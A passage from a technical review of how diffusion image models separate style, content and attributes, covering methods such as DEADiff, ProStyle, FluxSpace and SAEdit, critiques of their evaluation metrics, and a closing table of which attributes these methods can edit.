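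They credit the improvement to using the diffusion model's own gradients instead of CLIP. To show that the two models organise pictures differently, they moved in equal steps between pairs of prompts such as "Person" and "Old person" and tracked the resulting pictures in CLIP's feature space. The path was far from straight, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47 between consecutive steps. But random jitter around any smooth path gives about −0.5, so the result may mostly reflect small, irregular changes in CLIP's features from one picture to the next.

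### The pullback method applied to the condition

*Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (Dehayem Kenfouo, Zweig and colleagues, 2026) computes directions without example pictures. It looks for small changes to the text embedding c that most affect the noise prediction, whereas Park and colleagues looked for small changes to the noisy image that most affect the U-Net's features. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of J_cᵀ J_c, where J_c is the matrix of derivatives of ε(x_t, t, c) with respect to c. The algorithm finds them by repeated multiplication, much as the earlier method does. It uses a frozen Stable Diffusion model and trains nothing.

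The pullback method is closely related to ELROND. If the pictures from a prompt differed from the average equally in every direction, the principal components of ELROND's gradients would also be eigenvectors of this kind of matrix. In practice, ELROND gives more weight to the ways the pictures actually differ, while the pullback method depends only on the network's sensitivity.

The aim is to get more varied pictures from one prompt. Each picture gets its own mixture of several leading directions, with no direction shared between pictures. The mixture is applied strongly at the start and fades out later. The test covered 500 captions with five pictures each, and used DINOv2, a vision network, to measure how similar the five pictures were. Lower values mean more variety.

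| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DDIM sampling | 0.595 | 0.690 |
| CADS, which adds random noise to the condition | 0.547 | 0.637 |
| TPSO, which optimises changes to the prompt embedding | 0.514 | 0.626 |
| Pullback directions | 0.566 | 0.564 |

The pullback directions gave the most variety on SDXL but less than both other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On SDXL they also reduced the match to the prompt the most, lowering the CLIP score from 32.0 to 31.4. The method chooses how strongly to apply a direction to each picture partly by maximising differences in DINO features, which favours it when variety is measured with DINO, but it also ranked first on SDXL by two other measures of variety. It gave the most variety on both models when filling in missing parts of pictures.

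In one side-by-side example, the four leading directions for the noisy image changed mostly local details and produced artifacts at higher strengths. The four leading directions for the condition changed the meaning more broadly, and each had a different effect. Dehayem Kenfouo and colleagues describe these as distinct semantic attributes, but they did not measure side effects. The directions are specific to one prompt and one noisy image, and the method recomputes them during generation, so a user can use them to vary that picture but not others.

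## What does DEADiff show about separating style from content?

NoiseCLR and similar methods find variations that a model can already draw, and a person then picks the useful ones. But users often want a particular style that they already have in a reference picture. For example, they may want a picture of a dog with the washes and colours of a watercolour of a harbour. An adapter is a small trained network that feeds the reference picture's features into a text-to-image model alongside the prompt. Adapters tend to copy the picture's content along with its style, so the dog may appear in a harbour that the prompt didn't mention. Researchers call this content leakage. The prompt also loses much of its influence.

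*DEADiff* (Qi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The task is stylised generation rather than editing, so the model draws a new picture from the prompt and has no original to preserve. A well-separated control should copy the reference image's style but not its subject, and the picture should follow the prompt for content. Qi and colleagues train new modules alongside the U-Net, the text encoder and CLIP's image encoder, which all stay frozen.

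DEADiff gives two reasons why earlier adapters copy the reference image. The encoder that reads the reference mixes style with subject matter, and the adapters were trained to reconstruct the reference itself. Because copying a visible picture is easier than following a caption, the model learns to neglect the caption. DEADiff's first remedy uses a property that Stable Diffusion already had, and its second is learned.

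### Layers that control different things

Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the existing property in *P+*, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its U-Net has 16 cross-attention layers, on grids from 64×64 down to 8×8. Normally every layer receives the same prompt, but Voynov and colleagues gave "green lizard" to the coarse layers (the small grids) and "red cube" to the fine ones, and the model generated a red lizard. When they swapped the prompts, it generated a green cube.

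Voynov and colleagues then tested 64 pairs of prompts such as "green bicycle, oil painting", switching more and more layers from one prompt to the other, starting at the 8×8 grid and working outwards. They used CLIP to measure which prompt each picture matched. Switching the coarse layers was enough to change the object, but the colour changed fully only after the fine layers had switched too. Style fell in between, and every layer contributed to it. The researchers trained nothing for these tests, so the layers' specialisation must come from ordinary training, but they describe the separation between layers as imperfect.

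Qi and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 15. They send content features only to layers 4 to 8, which are the 8×8 layer and four of the five 16×16 layers, and style features to the other eleven. The coarse layers also contribute to style, so keeping style features out of them should weaken the style slightly as well as remove the unwanted subject.

### Two encoders trained on pairs

The learned part consists mainly of two Q-Formers. A Q-Former is a small transformer with a fixed set of trainable query vectors, 16 here, that collect information from an image through cross-attention. Both Q-Formers take CLIP's features of the reference picture as input, along with the word "style" for one and "content" for the other.

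To train them, Qi and colleagues combined nearly 12,000 subject words with about 700 style words, roughly 14 styles per subject, and had the commercial generator Midjourney draw the results. They collected 1.06 million images from about 160,000 prompts. Training alternates equally between three tasks, all with the ordinary noise-prediction loss:

- The style Q-Former reads one picture, and the model has to denoise another picture made from the same prompt, with a caption that describes its content.
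- The content Q-Former reads one picture, and the model has to denoise a picture of the same subject in a different style, with the style words as its prompt.
- Both Q-Formers read the picture that the model has to denoise, so that together they leave out nothing important.

One weakness of the same-style pairs is that both images come from the same prompt, so they share a subject as well as a style. Qi and colleagues paired images this way because the same style words gave noticeably different looks when the subject changed. The caption already names the subject, so encoding it helps the style Q-Former little, but encoding details the caption omits, such as a typical background, can still help.

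The Q-Formers' output enters the network through a joint attention layer:

softmax(Q · concat(K_text, K_image)ᵀ / √d) · concat(V_text, V_image)

DEADiff trains new projections to produce the matrices K_image and V_image, and keeps the text projections frozen. The text and image vectors share one set of attention weights, so at each location, more weight on one means less on the other. Unlike DEADiff, IP-Adapter, a widely used earlier adapter, needs the user to set a strength λ. It computes attention to the image separately, multiplies the result by λ, and adds it to the output of the text attention.

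### How much each part contributes

Qi and colleagues started from a Q-Former trained by reconstruction, whose output went to all layers, and added the parts of DEADiff one at a time. They trained each version for 50,000 steps. They measured text alignment as the CLIP similarity between the picture and its prompt.

| Version | Text alignment | Style similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, all layers | 0.148 | 0.274 |
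| With the layer split | 0.224 | 0.259 |
| With same-style pairs as well | 0.286 | 0.222 |
| With same-subject pairs as well | 0.287 | 0.221 |
| Full DEADiff | 0.289 | 0.224 |

Text alignment rose by 0.141 in total. The layer split accounted for 0.076 of this, or about 54%, and the same-style pairs for another 44%. The content Q-Former and the joint reconstruction task added almost nothing to text alignment, but they let a user keep the reference's subject and describe a new style in the prompt.

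The 54% is only a rough measure of how much separation the frozen model supplied. The split was added before the pairs, and the shares might change if the order were reversed. Qi and colleagues also retrained the encoder for each version, so it could adapt to reaching only some of the layers. Still, the pairs did not contribute to that first gain, and the split works only because Stable Diffusion's layers already differed.

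But style similarity fell from 0.274 to 0.224 with this improvement. Most of the drop came with the same-style pairs. It may be partly lost style and partly reduced copying, which the measure does not distinguish well.

### What the style measure rewards

To measure style, Qi and colleagues use a program called CLIP Interrogator to write a prompt that fits the reference picture. They remove the parts about content and compute the CLIP similarity between the remaining words and the generated picture. This reduces how much copying a subject raises the score, but the method captures only style that words can describe and CLIP can recognise, and it depends on cleanly separating the style words from the content words.

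The main comparison used 32 style pictures, 35 prompts, and a version of DEADiff trained for the full 100,000 steps. In the user study, 24 people chose the best result for 21 combinations of prompt and reference.

| Method | Style similarity | Text alignment | Votes for style | Votes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InST | 0.215 | 0.237 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| CAST | 0.224 | 0.282 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| StyTr² | 0.214 | 0.282 | 16.1% | 13.1% |
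| T2I-Adapter | 0.241 | 0.224 | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| IP-Adapter | 0.274 | 0.155 | not included | not included |
| DEADiff | 0.229 | 0.284 | 65.4% | 69.0% |

InST needs a separate optimisation for each reference image. CAST and StyTr² restyle an existing image, which in this comparison Stable Diffusion had generated from the prompt. DEADiff matched their text alignment, which suggests that its adapter barely reduces how closely images follow the prompt.

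T2I-Adapter's results show the problem with the style measure. It scored higher than DEADiff on style similarity but received only 1.9% of the votes for style. Qi and colleagues describe its pictures at full strength as little more than rearrangements of the reference. When they lowered its strength to 0.8, text alignment rose to 0.287, about DEADiff's level, but style similarity dropped to 0.184. This is the best evidence for DEADiff in these tests because it compares the two methods' style when they follow the prompt about equally well. Qi and colleagues did not report a similar series for IP-Adapter, whose numbers come from a version without careful tuning.

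Later work supports the doubts about CLIP. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MegaStyle*, tested whether an image encoder, given one picture, ranks a picture in the same style as its closest match. CLIP succeeded 9% of the time, CSD (an encoder fine-tuned for style) 46%, and their own encoder 87%. Qwen-Image generated both the test pictures and their encoder's training pictures, which favours their encoder. On real artworks the figures were 40%, 70% and 85%. The test is only indirect evidence against Qi and colleagues' measure, because it compares pictures with each other and their measure compares words with pictures.

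Scores that compare the output directly with the reference have a worse fault: a method can score well by reproducing the reference. In the tests in *CleanStyle* (Feng, Lei and colleagues, 2026), IP-Adapter had by far the highest similarity to the reference (0.885 with CLIP, against 0.670 for DEADiff) and by far the lowest text alignment (0.135 against 0.239).

### DEADiff still leaks

Feng and colleagues also found that DEADiff copies content, including flowers and faces from the reference. Their method filters the style features without any training. It splits the K_image and V_image matrices into singular components, ordered by strength, keeps the strongest and shrinks the rest. If σ is the strength of a weaker component, the filter replaces it with

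σ′ = e^(−ασ) · σ

The constant α is larger early in generation, when the layout forms, and smaller later, to preserve fine texture. Feng and colleagues chose this rule after seeing that the weaker components alone reproduced the reference's objects. Applying the rule to DEADiff raised text alignment from 0.239 to 0.245. It also lowered similarity to the reference, measured with DINO, from 0.307 to 0.281, which they attribute to less copying. The changes are small, but they show that DEADiff's style features still contained content that could be removed.

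DEADiff has also fallen behind newer methods in user studies. Feng and colleagues had 43 people choose between seven methods, and DEADiff got under 4% of the votes on each question. In Gao and colleagues' study, it got 3% of the votes for style and 11% for following the prompt. They found that it often transferred little beyond the reference's basic colours, which they attributed to the limited range of styles in its training data. Some of the newer methods are built on larger models, so DEADiff's low share of the votes may not be due only to how it separates style from content.

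### Pairs with different subjects

ProStyle, from Lin, Wang and Zhao's *Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* (2026), is a closer comparison because it also uses a frozen Stable Diffusion 1.5, a CLIP image encoder and 16 style vectors. They trained it on 134,000 pairs that share a style but differ in both subject and background.

Their argument for such pairs is a small piece of mathematics. Let N be the reference's own subject and background, and X everything else the network receives, including the shared style. Suppose N gives no extra information about the average noise to predict once X is known. If f is a noise predictor and f̄ is the same predictor averaged over N, their expected squared errors differ by

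error(f) − error(f̄) = E‖f − f̄‖²

If the reference's subject is irrelevant to the target, any dependence on it adds to the loss. For example, if the subject raises a predicted value by 0.1 half the time and lowers it by 0.1 otherwise, the squared error rises by 0.01 on average. This assumption can fail with DEADiff's same-prompt pairs, because a detail in the reference may help predict the target.

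ProStyle also modifies the layer split. It applies the style vectors at full strength in 11 layers and at 0.05 strength in the other five, to recover some of the style that a strict split loses. A second set of modules then adds detail from the full reference features.

Lin and colleagues measure leakage directly by having a vision-language model list the objects in the reference and the output. The score is the share of the reference's objects, excluding the requested subject, that also appear in the output. If the reference shows a tree, a bench and a boat, and only the tree appears in the output, the score is one third. These scores agreed with human annotations 87% of the time. ProStyle leaked less than DEADiff and did better on matching the requested subject, text alignment and style similarity. IP-Adapter, running on the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5, had a marginally better style score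 than ProStyle but leaked 7.2 times as much.

Most of the test styles also appeared in ProStyle's training data, which gives it an advantage. On the ten styles that did not, it still had the best text alignment and the least leakage of all the methods.

Gao and colleagues also train on pairs with different subjects. Qi and colleagues had found Midjourney too inconsistent for this, but Gao and colleagues report that Qwen-Image keeps a style consistent across subjects when the style description is detailed enough. They generated 1.4 million pictures from 170,000 style prompts. The same architecture had a style score of 35 after training on a dataset with inconsistent pairs, 51 after training on one with few styles, and 76 after training on theirs. Their method fine-tunes the image network, FLUX, so the scores reflect the training data much more than any separation of style from content that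 FLUX had already learned.

### Separation without new training

A pre-trained IP-Adapter can help test how well the frozen network's own structure separates style from content, because the adapter's training used no style pairs. *Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement* (Dong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds no training and changes only the strength λ, varying it by layer and by step in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

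The reference's layout and objects came mostly through the deep blocks, the same coarse region that Voynov and colleagues had identified, and its texture came through the shallow ones. Supplying the reference only at the beginning of generation affected mainly layout and colour. Supplying it in the middle brought in content and style, and supplying it near the end brought in texture and fine detail. The reference's strength is the product of a value for the step and a value for the block. The block value is 0.1 for the deepest blocks, 0.4 for intermediate ones and 0.7 for the shallowest.

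Dong and colleagues also describe the reference image's content in words and use that description as a negative condition. The unconditional prediction in classifier-free guidance becomes a mix of 70% the usual prediction and 30% the prediction for the unwanted content, so guidance steers the image away from that content. In a user study of six methods, theirs received 29.2% of the preferences and the unmodified IP-Adapter received 8.4%. They found no automatic measure they considered suitable, so there is no figure for how much content still leaks. A person also has to choose the strengths and name the content, which is a kind of supervision even though it trains no weights.

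Another approach cleans the reference before it reaches the diffusion model. Le, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a frozen Stable Cascade, another text-to-image model, and a set of pictures with known content and style labels. They assume that each picture's CLIP embedding is a sum:

z = μ + a_content + b_style + remainder

Here μ is the average embedding, and a and b are the contributions of that content and that style. TRACE fits these contributions by least squares, finds the main directions in which the content contributions vary, and subtracts part of the style reference's embedding along those directions. It reduced one measure of leakage by 29.5% compared with other stylisation methods, but it also changes the attention and the guidance, so the reduction can't be attributed to the subtraction alone.

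If a CLIP embedding were exactly the sum of a content part and a style part, the same change of style would move it in the same way whatever the picture shows. *StyleComposer* (2026) tests this with five scenes, 23 rotations of the colours in each, and 12 changes of texture, and finds that the same edit moves the embedding differently for different scenes. Subtraction can therefore remove some content but cannot be expected to remove all of it. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained mainly to generate often leave content and style mixed, and adds a contrastive loss to separate them.

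These results make it harder to tell where style and content get mixed. DEADiff, ProStyle and IP-Adapter all process the reference image with CLIP's image encoder, which is not part of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some leakage may therefore come from style and content being mixed in CLIP's output, rather than from the diffusion model failing to separate them.

### Artists who bring their subjects along

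Text prompts don't pass through the image encoder, so they give another view of what the diffusion model does. In *The Cow of Rembrandt*, Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025) used SDXL to generate pictures from 16,000 prompts that combined 80 objects with 50 artists and movements. For each picture, they compared the regions that the object word and the style word attended to. On average, these regions overlapped less than those of other word pairs in the same prompt.

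How well the model separated content from style depended on the words in the prompt. It kept giraffes and sheep clearly distinct from the style, but it hardly separated "person" from it. Rembrandt was the only artist whose region overlapped the object's region more than the baseline, and in one picture the model put clothes on a cow. When asked for a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, the model also drew a woman.

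Ferrara and colleagues measure whether the style and content words act in different places, but a good style control would act on the whole picture without changing what it shows. If the style word affects only the background, the giraffe may not look painted in that style.

*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (August 2026), a study of artists' styles in h-space, raises the same issue. Its clusters come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 500 paintings each by Van Gogh and Monet, at t = 0, 10, 25 and 50. The paper concludes that style is stable across timesteps but does not state the length of the schedule. On the usual scale of 1000, an image at t = 50 has very little noise, with √ᾱ_t still about 0.98. If t = 50 were instead the end of a 50-step schedule, the paintings would be nearly pure noise, and such distinct clusters would be surprising. The 1000-step scale is therefore more likely, and on that scale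 the study did not test the first half of generation, where Kwon and colleagues made their h-space edits.

The clusters may also partly reflect subject matter, since the two painters painted different things. The method trains a small network for each artist, on 500 to 1,800 paintings, to produce a shift in h-space while Stable Diffusion stays frozen. Textual inversion, which trains only a new word embedding, produced images closer to the real paintings for all three artists tested (an FID of 7.7 against 9.5 for Van Gogh), but the h-space shift gave more varied images. For Nicholas Roerich, who painted mostly mountains, the shift turned a field of trees into mountain-like shapes.

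## Do the findings carry over to transformer-based image models?

Nearly all the models discussed so far use a U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, two leading open image models from 2024, use a transformer instead, and *Generative Models* (2026) describes diffusion transformers as a dominant family of modern generators. A transformer keeps the same number of image tokens from its first layer to its last, so it has no bottleneck and therefore no h-space. Researchers have had to look for controls elsewhere.

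### What changed inside the model

Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux also train differently, by flow matching. It mixes a picture with noise along a straight line, with t running from 0 to 1:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε

The network learns to predict the velocity v = ε − x_0, the direction from the image to the noise. The noise prediction can be computed from the velocity as ε = x_t + (1 − t) · v. These models therefore still have a gradient field, and methods that only add and subtract noise predictions can work on them.

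The bigger change is how text enters the model. A U-Net uses the same text embedding at every cross-attention layer. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux join text and image tokens into one sequence and apply attention to all of it, so the text vectors also change from layer to layer as they take in information from the image. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) reports that in the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3, this sequence has 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens, 77 from CLIP and 256 from the language model T5.

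The prompt also influences the model through modulation. *TokenVerse* (2025) explains that a small network combines the timestep with a single CLIP vector for the whole prompt, and the result scales and shifts each channel of the activations.

### FluxSpace: editing the attention outputs

Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2024), in *FluxSpace*, look for controls in the outputs of the joint attention layers of FLUX.1-dev. They leave the model frozen and train no other components. They use only the blocks that keep separate feature spaces for text and image, because in those blocks the text affects the image through attention alone.

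Suppose a user wants to add eyeglasses to a generated portrait. At each step, the method computes every such layer's output l three times for the same image tokens x: with the portrait's own prompt c, with the edit prompt c_e ("eyeglasses"), and with the empty prompt ∅. The empty-prompt output stands for what the layer makes of the picture without any text. The method removes from the "eyeglasses" output the part that points the same way, and adds the rest to the ordinary output:

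l′ = l(x, c_e) − [⟨l(x, c_e), l(x, ∅)⟩ / ‖l(x, ∅)‖²] · l(x, ∅)

l_new = l(x, c) + λ · l′

If the empty prompt gives (2, 0) and "eyeglasses" gives (3, 1), the projection leaves (0, 1). Plain subtraction, as in classifier-free guidance, would leave (1, 1), which would also strengthen what the layer already produces for this picture.

FluxSpace's projection makes the edit direction perpendicular to the picture's existing content, but not to other attributes. If the "eyeglasses" direction also makes a face look older, it will still do so after the projection. Haas and colleagues dealt with this in h-space by subtracting a named age direction, which FluxSpace does not do.

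The method also uses a mask to limit where the edit applies. It measures how strongly each image location attends to the edit prompt, rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, and applies the edit only where they pass a threshold, 0.5 by default. In one example, adding sunglasses without the mask changed the person's expression more. The attention direction alone therefore did not fully isolate the edit, and some of the method's precision comes from the mask.

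To change an image's overall style, FluxSpace edits the CLIP vector used in modulation. It removes the part of the edit prompt's vector that lies along the original prompt's vector, then blends the remainder into the original. The new vector modulates only the text features, while the original vector still modulates the image features.

### How well FluxSpace isolates an edit

Dalva and colleagues tested two edits, eyeglasses and smile, on 60 images. CLIP scores measured how well the result matched the edit, and DINO scores measured how similar it stayed to the original. Fifty people rated the edits from 1 to 5. Each pair of scores in the table lists eyeglasses first, then smile.

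| Method | Model | Match to the edit (CLIP) | Similarity to the original (DINO) | User rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEDITS++ | SDXL | 0.372, 0.363 | 0.918, 0.911 | 3.04 |
| TurboEdit | SDXL-Turbo | 0.363, 0.369 | 0.895, 0.908 | 2.75 |
| Concept Sliders | FLUX.1-dev | 0.288, 0.362 | 0.786, 0.868 | 3.34 |
| RF-Inversion | FLUX.1-dev | 0.305, 0.344 | 0.936, 0.913 | 2.91 |
| FluxSpace | FLUX.1-dev | 0.318, 0.350 | 0.940, 0.935 | 4.19 |

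FluxSpace preserved the original image best, but both SDXL methods matched the requested edit better. Weaker edits would also produce this pattern. The comparison with RF-Inversion is more convincing, because both methods use the same model and FluxSpace did better on both measures for both edits. The NoiseCLR study scored other attributes before and after an edit, but Dalva and colleagues did not, so we don't know whether adding eyeglasses also made people look older.

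The method computes a new direction for every picture at every step. Only the edit prompt and its settings carry over between pictures. Each edit used the same settings throughout the test, but the settings differed between edits. Eyeglasses needed a strength of 5 from step 3 of 30, and a smile needed a strength of 8 from step 5. Starting earlier changed the picture more and kept less of the original.

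FluxSpace also has trouble with real photographs. Dalva and colleagues combined it with RF-Inversion, which uses a correction term to keep the result close to the photograph instead of finding noise that Flux would turn into exactly that photograph. They therefore ran their main tests on images generated by Flux.

Later comparisons are less favourable to FluxSpace. *SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people compared its edits with FluxSpace's at three strengths, with both methods running on Flux. People preferred SAEdit for preserving the image in 59% of comparisons and for following the prompt in 92%. FluxSpace was nearly as good at preserving the image but much worse at making the requested change, which supports the suspicion that some of its high similarity scores come from weak edits.

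Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Barycentric Guidance*, adapted FluxSpace to FLUX.1 Kontext, an editing version of Flux, and tried to change facial expressions by exact amounts. FluxSpace's error was 0.476, against 0.29 to 0.32 for the other four methods. This is weaker evidence than the SAEdit comparison because FluxSpace was not designed for Kontext.

### A direct comparison with a U-Net

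In *Latent Space Disentanglement in Diffusion Transformers Enables Precise Zero-shot Semantic Editing* (2024), Shuai, Wu and colleagues conclude that diffusion transformers have an inherently disentangled latent space and that U-Nets do not. They define the latent space as the noisy image tokens and the text tokens together. Their earlier paper, *Latent Space Disentanglement in Diffusion Transformers Enables Zero-shot Fine-grained Semantic Editing* (2024), requires a disentangled space to be decomposable, so that changing one attribute leaves the others alone, and effective, so that a change in the space produces the matching change in the image.

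To measure this, they took 2,000 CelebA photographs with yes-or-no labels and added noise up to 75% of the schedule. A frozen model then regenerated each photograph twice, once with a prompt that gave the correct label and once with the label reversed. If a is the distance from the original to the correctly prompted result, and b the distance to the reversed one, the score is

SDE = a/b + b

Lower values are better. The ratio falls when reversing the label makes a difference, and the second term falls when the picture still stays close to the original.

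| Attribute | Stable Diffusion 2 (U-Net) | Stable Diffusion 3 (transformer) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (transformer) | Flux (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.42 | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Gender | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Expression | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Hair | 1.29 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.21 |
| Eyeglasses | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| Hat | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.08 |

The transformers did better than the U-Net on every attribute except gender, where Stable Diffusion 3.5 only matched it. But the score has a serious flaw, because a model that ignores the label completely can score about as well as the transformers in the table. For such a model, a equals b and the score is 1 + b, so a reconstruction error of 0.1 gives 1.10.

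More accurate reconstruction also lowers the score on its own. For a given a, the best possible value is 2√a, which is 1.41 when a is 0.5 and 0.63 when a is 0.1. The newer models may have scored better simply because they redraw faces more accurately.

To look for a mechanism, Shuai and colleagues also generated pictures from prompts such as "a red car" and trained classifiers to recognise the colour from the colour word's attention map. They then applied these classifiers to the object word's attention map. The results for "car" were near chance in the transformer, but in the U-Net the map for "car" still contained information about the colour. Shuai and colleagues attribute the transformer's cleaner maps to joint attention.

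This result is more informative than the SDE scores, but it covers only colours and objects, and only one way words can affect each other. *DCEdit* (2025) examined the attention between text tokens in Flux and found that the tokens compete, which confuses their meanings and activates the wrong parts of the picture.

### Text and image have to move together

Shuai and colleagues also edited images by moving the text embedding along the difference between two prompts, much as Wu and colleagues did in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Seven of the twelve kinds of edit worked, including intensifying a smile and making a face older. The five that failed included enlarging an object and adding a coat.

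All twelve worked when the researchers also changed the noisy image tokens. Using the frozen model's noise predictions, they adjusted the tokens until the prediction for the edited prompt approached the prediction for the target attribute, with a penalty for drifting from the original. On their benchmark, changing both kinds of token altered the background less (LPIPS distance 0.134) than changing only the text (0.184) or only the image (0.190). So moving along a direction in the text embedding does not give complete control in these models.

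Two limits from the U-Net experiments reappear. Noising a photograph to 15% of the schedule left too little room to change a smile. From 55% upwards, the model randomly changed the person's age, ethnicity or glasses unless the prompt specified them. Pushing the expression too far also began to change the person's ethnicity.

### Separation in the text encoders

Flux relies mainly on T5 to encode the prompt, so some of its separation could come from T5. The evidence about T5 is mixed. Mannering and colleagues embedded prompts for portraits with different emotions. In CLIP, the two main directions of variation formed a plane that largely matched a standard psychological scheme, which arranges emotions from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. They found no such plane in T5 or in QwenVL, a newer encoder.

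Kamenetsky and colleagues found that subtracting one prompt's T5 embedding from another's, such as "a person" from "a smiling person", gave directions that were too weak or changed unrelated parts of the scene. They trained a sparse autoencoder on T5's output for 12 million prompts. It describes each word with about 300 active features out of 65,536, and an edit changes only the features that rise most between the two prompts. The resulting directions preserved the picture better and also worked in Stable Diffusion 3.5 without retraining, so they can't depend on the details of Flux's image network.

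SAEdit failed when adding a beard to a woman because the edit also turned her into a man. The same thing happened in Park and colleagues' face models, which had no text encoder. The most likely cause in both cases is that few training photographs show women with beards, and neither a transformer nor a better text encoder removes the resulting correlation between beards and men.

Skierś and colleagues' gradient method also carries over to Flux Schnell, a fast version of Flux, where they ran it on joined CLIP and T5 embeddings.

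### Controls in modulation, layers and colour channels

The modulation vector is a new place to look for disentangled directions. *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) questions whether generation needs the CLIP vector, but reports that shifting it can change hair length or the style of a car. This fits FluxSpace's use of the same vector for overall appearance.

In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such vectors in transformers that take a class label instead of a prompt. The embeddings of different ImageNet classes had cosine similarities above 99%, and removing up to two thirds of the dimensions left image quality largely unchanged. A few dimensions carried most of the meaning, but they didn't necessarily each carry a different attribute.

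Activations inside the transformer are similarly concentrated. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) reports that a few channels in Flux have extremely large values, and that copying these values from one prompt's image generation into another's transfers particular attributes instead of mixing the pictures indiscriminately. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) also describes steering Flux with sparse features, though the architecture's normalisation caused difficulties.

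Layers may specialise less in a transformer than in a U-Net. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, coarse layers determined the object and fine layers the colour, and DEADiff used this to separate style from content. A transformer has no coarse and fine grids. *TexTailor* (2026) removed, disabled or strengthened one block at a time in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Qwen Image, and found that different attributes responded similarly across the blocks. Some blocks do matter more than others, such as the ninth block of Stable Diffusion 3, which *Seg4Diff* (2025) found especially important for linking words to image regions, but a block that matters for every attribute can't be used to control only one.

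Colour is partly separate from other image attributes even before the transformer processes the image. Flux works on images compressed by an autoencoder, and *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) found that this compressed form organises colours by hue, saturation and lightness, which allows colour control without training. *StyleComposer* found that three of the compressed form's 16 dimensions captured 93.0% of the change in colour edits, but also 55.6% of the change in texture edits and 38.6% in structure edits. If the changes were spread evenly across the dimensions, three would capture about 19%.

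This separation does not depend on the transformer. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) found that one of the four channels in Stable Diffusion's compressed images encodes only colour, while the others mix colour, brightness and shape to varying degrees.

### Too many changes at once

A cleaner edit in Flux than in Stable Diffusion 2 doesn't by itself show that transformers separate factors better. The newer models are larger and were trained on more data, with captions that describe more of each picture's attributes. The text encoders differ too. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) lists two CLIP encoders and T5 for Stable Diffusion 3, whereas Stable Diffusion 2 has a single CLIP encoder.

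To isolate the effect of the architecture, researchers would have to train a U-Net and a transformer on the same pictures and captions, with the same text encoder and training objective, and apply the same edits to both. Shuai and colleagues compared already trained models, so their results can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effects of these other factors.

*Asuka-FM* (2026), which describes a transformer that trains on consumer hardware, has the same problem. Changing the tag "pink hair" to "blue hair" with the same starting noise altered only the hair, and the paper attributes this to the architecture. But the evidence is one pair of images, there is no U-Net for comparison, and the prompts use separate tags for separate attributes, which is already a form of supervision.

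Small-scale experiments provide little evidence that the transformer architecture by itself separates factors. Farid and colleagues found that diffusion transformers failed on unseen combinations of factors when the labels were incomplete, much as U-Nets had.

### Models that learn to edit

Some newer models take a picture and an instruction, such as "make her smile", and return the edited picture. Mannering and colleagues name FLUX.1 Kontext, Qwen Image Edit and FLUX.2 as popular open examples. *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing* (2025) describes how these models receive the original picture as extra tokens that take part in the joint attention. Because their developers trained them to carry out edits, a clean result is not evidence that an ordinary text-to-image model had already separated the attributes.

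Even this training does not guarantee isolation. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) found that the person's identity often drifted in Kontext, especially after large edits such as adding a beard. In SAEdit's user study, people preferred edits made by the frozen Flux model with a sparse autoencoder over Kontext's in 70% of comparisons, but the study tested gradual changes in edit strength, which Kontext does not directly support.

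## Which attributes can these methods control, and which can they not?

Wu and colleagues give the most explicit list of what a frozen model can and cannot change. They collected attributes that earlier researchers had used to test disentanglement, wrote a pair of prompts for each, learned the 50 mixing weights on five pictures and judged the results by eye. The method worked for painting styles, weather, building materials and facial expressions, but not for hats, hair colour, earrings, cake toppings or removing people from a street.

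The table compares this list with the results for other methods. For contrast, it includes one system that is not frozen, *Alterbute* (Reiss, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tunes SDXL to change the colour, texture, material and shape of objects. "Success" means the attribute changed and little else appeared to. "Partial" means the change had clear side effects, or worked only in some cases or with special settings. "Not tested" means the papers for that column report no result.

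| Attribute | Wu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | h-space edits, small face models | Dalva and Yanardag, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Token and attention edits, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux | Reiss and colleagues, fine-tuned SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing or painting style | Success | Partial | Success | Success | Not tested |
| Weather, time of day | Success | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
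| Material | Success (wood, brick) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Success |
| Age, gender | Success | Partial | Partial | Success (age) | Not tested |
| Expression | Success | Partial | Not tested | Success (smile) | Not tested |
| Hats, glasses, small decorations | Failure | Partial | Partial (glasses) | Success (glasses) | Not tested |
| Make-up, facial hair | Not tested | Partial (beards) | Success (lipstick, moustache) | Partial (beards) | Not tested |
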